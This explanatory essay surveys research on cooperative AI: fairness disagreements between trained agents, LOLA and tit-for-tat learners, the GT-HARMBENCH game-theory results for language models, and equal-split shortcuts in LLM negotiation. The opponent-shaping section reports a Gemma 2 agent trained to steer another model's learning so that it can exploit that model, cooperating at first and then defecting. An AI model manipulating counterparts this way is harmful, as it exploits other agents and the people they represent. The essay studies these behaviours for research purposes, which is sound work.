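Many experiments with learning agents avoid disputes over how to divide the gains by using games like the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious joint goal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when agents trained to cooperate could reasonably aim for several different outcomes. The worry is that companies might train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on what makes a deal fair.

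### Three welfare functions, three outcomes

Their simplest example is the game from earlier in which meeting at the café gives the players (4, 1), meeting at the park gives them (2, 2), and missing each other gives both nothing. The players can disagree about where to meet even if neither is selfish, because they may use different welfare functions to score the outcomes:

| Outcome | Sum of payoffs | Worst-off player's payoff | Product of payoffs |
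|---|---|---|---|
| Café (4, 1) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Park (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss (3, 1.5 on average) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Maximising the sum of the payoffs selects the café, and maximising the worst-off player's payoff selects the park. Maximising the product, which is Nash's bargaining rule with a fallback of zero, selects a coin toss. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each player the same fraction of the most they could get, also selects the coin toss, with each player getting three quarters of their maximum.

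All of these rules are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change an outcome's score. Impartiality rules out some demands. If the two equilibria were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer (1, 11), but it has a smaller total, a larger gap and a lower payoff for the worst-off player. Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial welfare function would favour it. In the original Battle of the Sexes, where the payoffs are (2, 1) and (1, 2), impartial players can toss a coin. Disagreement between fairness rules, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement, is a problem mainly in asymmetric games.

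Some of this disagreement may come from the units used to measure payoffs. Doubling the second player's numbers turns the payoffs into (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the coin toss is then best, or tied for best, under all three rules in the table. The coin toss has the highest product before and after the change, because Nash's product rule doesn't depend on units. The other two rules, the sum and the worst-off payoff, do depend on units, so two agents could both use the sum and still disagree if they measured the payoffs differently.

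### Two ways to train a cooperative agent

The first algorithm in the study is called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) in whatever direction raises its own payoff, as if the other agent's policy were fixed. LOLA adds a second term to each adjustment:

(effect of the opponent's policy on my payoff) × (effect of my policy on the direction in which the opponent learns).

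Suppose Ann and Ben are learning to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ann retaliates when Ben defects, he will learn to cooperate more, which benefits her. An ordinary learner ignores this benefit, but LOLA takes it into account and so learns to retaliate. Two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate through tit for tat, even though each has no welfare function and maximises only its own payoff.

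The second algorithm is a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Lerer and Peysakhovich designed to maximise the sum of payoffs. The designer chooses a welfare function, and the algorithm trains a pair of policies that maximises it, along with a separate punishment policy. After each move by the other agent, it compares the actual rewards with those the cooperative move would have produced. If the other agent seems to be gaining by defecting, it switches to the punishment policy for a while. In Stastny and colleagues' version, this policy makes the other agent's reward as low as possible.

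They trained these agents with two welfare functions, the sum of payoffs and that sum minus a penalty for inequality. Inequality was measured over recent rewards so that the players could take turns. If we apply the penalty to a single meeting, the café scores 5 − 3β and the park scores 4, where β is the penalty per unit of inequality, so the park scores higher when β is above 1/3.

The study used four games:

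| Repeated game | Do fairness rules disagree? | Can an agent gain by defecting? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | No | Yes |
| Café and park (4, 1 or 2, 2) | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The two do best when each collects only its own colour.

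The asymmetric version always has two coins on the grid. Both agents must move onto the "cooperation coin" together to take it, but only the agent of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff but benefits one agent more than the other. An inequality-averse rule would let the agent that benefits less occasionally take a disagreement coin without being punished.

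### What happened when the agents met

Stastny and colleagues tested agents with the partners they had trained with, then with partners from separate training runs. They scored each pair by how close it came to the best possible outcome under whichever welfare function was more favourable. In the café and park game, a pair therefore scores 1 if it always meets at the café or always meets at the park, and 0 if the agents always miss each other. The score measures whether the agents avoided costly conflict, and doesn't penalise either way of dividing the gains.

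In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different welfare functions generally did much worse.

LOLA agents also failed in the café and park game. Some pairs learned to meet at the café and others at the park, so agents from different pairs often missed each other. Separately trained agents can end up with different habits even when a coin toss would satisfy everyone. Stastny and colleagues note that LOLA would also fail in the symmetric version, so its failure here doesn't show that unfairness was the obstacle. The tit-for-tat agents are better evidence of that, because the matched pairs had also trained separately and still did fairly well.

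These are the scores for tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game, including agents that could switch between the two rules:

| First agent's rule | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequality-averse | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Matched pairs scored 0.82 and 0.95. Mismatched pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent used which rule. This is probably because only the agent that benefits less from cooperation coins has a reason to stop taking them. If that agent is inequality-averse, it takes disagreement coins to catch up. Its partner, which aims for the largest total payoff, treats this as defection and punishes it. If we swap the rules, the agent that benefits less keeps taking cooperation coins, so its partner has nothing to punish. Stastny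 and colleagues do report that agents sometimes punished partners who were only following a different impartial rule.

The pair that scored 0.12 did so even though each agent was trying to maximise a measure of how well both were doing. Their harmful conflict came from disagreement about fairness combined with a willingness to punish.

These experiments are small, and some of the researchers' selection affects the results. Training with the sum of payoffs sometimes produced agents that met at the park, and the researchers discarded those runs. They also sorted LOLA's policies by welfare function after training. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all of these policies were close to egalitarian, so the policies in "mismatched" LOLA pairs differed little, and these pairs did only slightly worse than matched ones. The results show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it would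 occur between commercial systems.

### Agents that can change their fairness rule

Stastny and colleagues address this by giving an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function, and if its partner's behaviour fits a different function in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour it still classifies as defection, so it no longer mistakes a disagreement about fairness for cheating.

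Suppose Ann always goes to the café and Ben accepts either place. If Ben picks at random until they meet, he has a 50% chance of finding her each time, so on average they miss each other only once before meeting. In the café and park experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable rule in common.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, the pair that scored 0.12 reached 0.69 when only the second agent was flexible, and 0.91 when only the first or both were. But an agent using the sum scored lower with a flexible partner (0.69) than with one that also used the sum (0.82), perhaps because the flexible agent sometimes started with the other rule. The published table has no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

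The drawback is that a flexible agent ends up following the rule of any partner that refuses to change. Suppose the first player's developer can build an agent that always insists on the café, and the second player's developer can build one that always insists on the park. Each could instead build a flexible agent. If two flexible agents meet at each place half the time, and we ignore the few rounds they spend finding each other, the developers face this game:

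| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on the park |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent insists on the café** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken between the developers. In the mixed equilibrium, each builds a stubborn agent one time in three, so in one pair in nine both agents are stubborn and never meet. Flexible agents prevent many failures, but they move the contest over the division from the agents to their developers.

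Stastny and colleagues also give a more general argument. Suppose each agent's policy is part of an equilibrium and each follows the rule that favours its own side. The first agent can't get more by insisting on the café against a partner who insists on the park than it would get by going to the park, or meeting at the park wouldn't be an equilibrium. So the first agent gets at most 2, and by the same reasoning the second gets at most 1. An agent that is robust enough to beat these limits is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so others can exploit it. (Their appendix states the limits for any mismatched pair, but the equilibrium argument supports them only when each agent favours its own side.)

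Even getting 2 and 1 requires some way to coordinate. Without one, each agent may treat the other's choice as a violation and so keep going to its own favourite place, leaving both with nothing. The experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, which real negotiators have reasons to hide. The agents choose from a short list of welfare functions that their designers wrote, and Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might instead discuss which principles to use.

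### Language models that shape their opponents

LOLA requires information about how its opponent learns, and the effect of its own policy on that learning is hard to calculate for large models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) presents a way to influence a language model as it learns without that information or that calculation. Both players in the paper's repeated games were Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters.

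An ordinary learner in this study observes the rules and the last round, and updates after every 20-round episode to increase its own reward. The "shaper" also observes a running count of past outcomes. It updates only after five episodes, by which time its opponent has updated several times. Training therefore rewards the shaper for moves that change what its opponent learns, even if those moves reduce its own reward at first.

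The table gives average payoffs per round after training. For the last game, the researchers changed the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies (zero-sum) | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
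| Prisoner's Dilemma with a cooperative shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

The first three results are exploitative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent ends up with less than it could get by always defecting, and the shaper gets more than any extortion strategy could guarantee. The shaper cooperates often at first, then gradually stops while its opponent keeps cooperating. The opponent has learned a bad strategy rather than made a reasonable concession.

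Chicken is the clearest case of a dispute over terms. Two ordinary learners already avoided crashing, because each training run settled on one of the two equilibria. Each player won some of the runs, so both averaged 2.00. With a shaper, the total payoff hardly changed (3.99 instead of 4.00), but the shaper won every time, so shaping determined who yielded without making the agents cooperate more or less.

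In the last two results, the shaper and its opponent cooperated. Ordinary learners hunted hare in 90% of the Stag Hunt runs, whereas a shaper led its opponent to hunt stag. The shaper was maximising its own payoff, as in Chicken, but in Stag Hunt the outcome that was best for the shaper was also best for its opponent. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, both players cooperated nearly all the time. The shaper's payoff of 5.88 includes its bonus for mutual cooperation, so it doesn't mean that the shaper received twice its opponent's share.

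Garcia Segura and colleagues also checked whether the shaper succeeded only because it saw more of the game's history. An ordinary learner given a summary of past play did not learn to shape its opponents. But they tested only one small model, which was limited to a single token for each move. The opponents also kept learning from their games with the shaper. Many deployed models don't update this way, so the danger is greatest for systems that companies keep training on their interactions.

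### What recent models do without special training

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers used GPT-5.1, also one of the 15, to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each structured as one of six standard games. In one story, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the main tests, the same model advised each side separately, so it was in effect playing against itself.

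The table shows how often the models reached an outcome with the largest total payoff. In Coordination, the players have to choose the same option but don't care which.

| Game | Main obstacle | Average of 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each gains by defecting | 47% | 98% | 9% |
| Stag Hunt | Each needs to trust the other | 57% | 70% | 31% |
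| Coordination | They must guess the same option | 80% | 91% | 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | They must guess the same option, but prefer different ones | 47% | 68% | 57% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to yield | 77% | 92% | 79% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, low scores are failures to cooperate, because the players have no dispute over how to cooperate. In Battle of the Sexes, unlike in Coordination, the players want different options, and the average success rate is 33 points lower. The models did slightly worse than two players choosing at random, who would match half the time.

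Willingness to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma was also a poor guide to success in Battle of the Sexes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in both games, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 84% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 44% in Battle of the Sexes, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2% and 50%. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.15. Training a model to stop defecting may therefore do little to help it settle disputes over terms.

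We can't attribute the whole 33-point gap to conflicting preferences. In the Coordination stories, models tended to choose whichever option came first, which helped two copies of the same model to match. When Cobben and colleagues randomised the order in a version with explicit payoffs, success fell by 10.5 points on average. A failure to match in Battle of the Sexes is also ambiguous, because either both players insisted on their own favourite or both gave way.

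The weakness in Battle of the Sexes also appeared in earlier work. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of comparisons between language models and people, covers an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 and other models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination.

The 77% for Chicken looks much better, but it doesn't show who got the better deal, because in many of the stories one player yielding gives as large a total as both yielding. Cobben and colleagues then added messages and contracts to the stories for six of the models, which raised crashes from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. The models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. This is a best response if the other side does swerve, but it ends in a crash when each side expects the other to swerve.

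A trusted mediator worked much better. The mediator privately recommended an action to each player, like the signalling device that helped Ann and Ben in Chicken. Across all six games, this raised the share of choices with the largest total by 31 points. The models only read descriptions of these arrangements and didn't negotiate or sign anything.

The benchmark provides little evidence about normative disagreement, because all of its games are symmetric, and maximizing the sum of payoffs, the worst-off player's payoff or the product of payoffs leads to the same outcomes in every story except some of those based on Chicken. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so stronger models released since then may do better.

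Negotiations between AI agents can fail because the agents agree too easily. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash negotiated over shared resources they needed for different projects. Both agents asked for the same amount of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of these rounds ended without the best available outcome. For example, if Ann's project needs eight units and Ben's needs two, splitting ten units equally leaves Ann unable to finish hers and gives Ben three units he can't use.

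The paper calls this "perfunctory fairness" and suggests that agents use equal division as a shortcut instead of finding out what each side needs. They miss the joint gain without visibly disputing who gets more. This happened in only 6.1% of all rounds, and equal requests occurring alongside poor outcomes doesn't prove that one caused the other. Still, an agent could look fair and agreeable in these rounds while leaving both clients worse off than they needed to be.

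### Should developers just build altruistic agents?

Developers could address selfishness by building agents that care about everyone, but the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that they have financial reasons to make agents hard to exploit. In its course, the foundation accepts that AI agents don't have to behave like self-interested people. It describes current language models as very accommodating and not very strategic, but expects this to change. It asks students to consider how Claude, which ran a small shop in Anthropic's office as an experiment, would behave if it were fine-tuned to do better at the job.

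Several models in Cobben and colleagues' tests defected in nearly every Prisoner's Dilemma, so "very accommodating" doesn't describe them all. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time. A model that seems cooperative in a story about public safety may therefore bargain quite differently when a client gives it a table of profits.

Some experiments also support the commercial argument. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding their shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, which is equivalent to α = 1. They found that in equilibrium the shaper would cooperate while its selfish opponent defected, so they rewarded the shaper for mutual cooperation instead. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average score fell by 6 points, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. A client whose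 agent may meet selfish opponents has good reason to want one that cooperates only when the other side does.

An agent can resist exploitation without being selfish. The tit-for-tat agents aimed at good outcomes for both players and punished partners who seemed to defect. But the same punishment made disagreements about fairness much more damaging. A client would want an agent that can tell a cheat from a partner with a different idea of fairness, but a selfish partner has an incentive to pretend that it only disagrees about what is fair.

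Suppose instead that every developer built altruistic agents, so nobody had to worry about exploitation. This would settle the café and park dispute only for some kinds of altruism. If both agents add α times the other's payoff to their own, they both prefer the café once α is above 1/2. But if one developer thinks altruism means maximising the total payoff and another thinks it means protecting the worst-off, their agents will still want to meet in different places, however committed they are to those principles.

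A shared fairness rule would help more, but clients may disagree about which one to adopt. The sum rule gives the first player's client 4 and the second player's client 1, while the worst-off rule gives each client 2. Clients could agree on a rule more easily before knowing which side each will be on. A client who expects to be in each position half the time would average 2.5 under the sum rule, 2.25 with the coin toss and 2 under the worst-off rule, so both clients would choose the sum rule. This won't persuade a client who expects to be the second player every time, such as a small supplier that always negotiates with the same large buyer.
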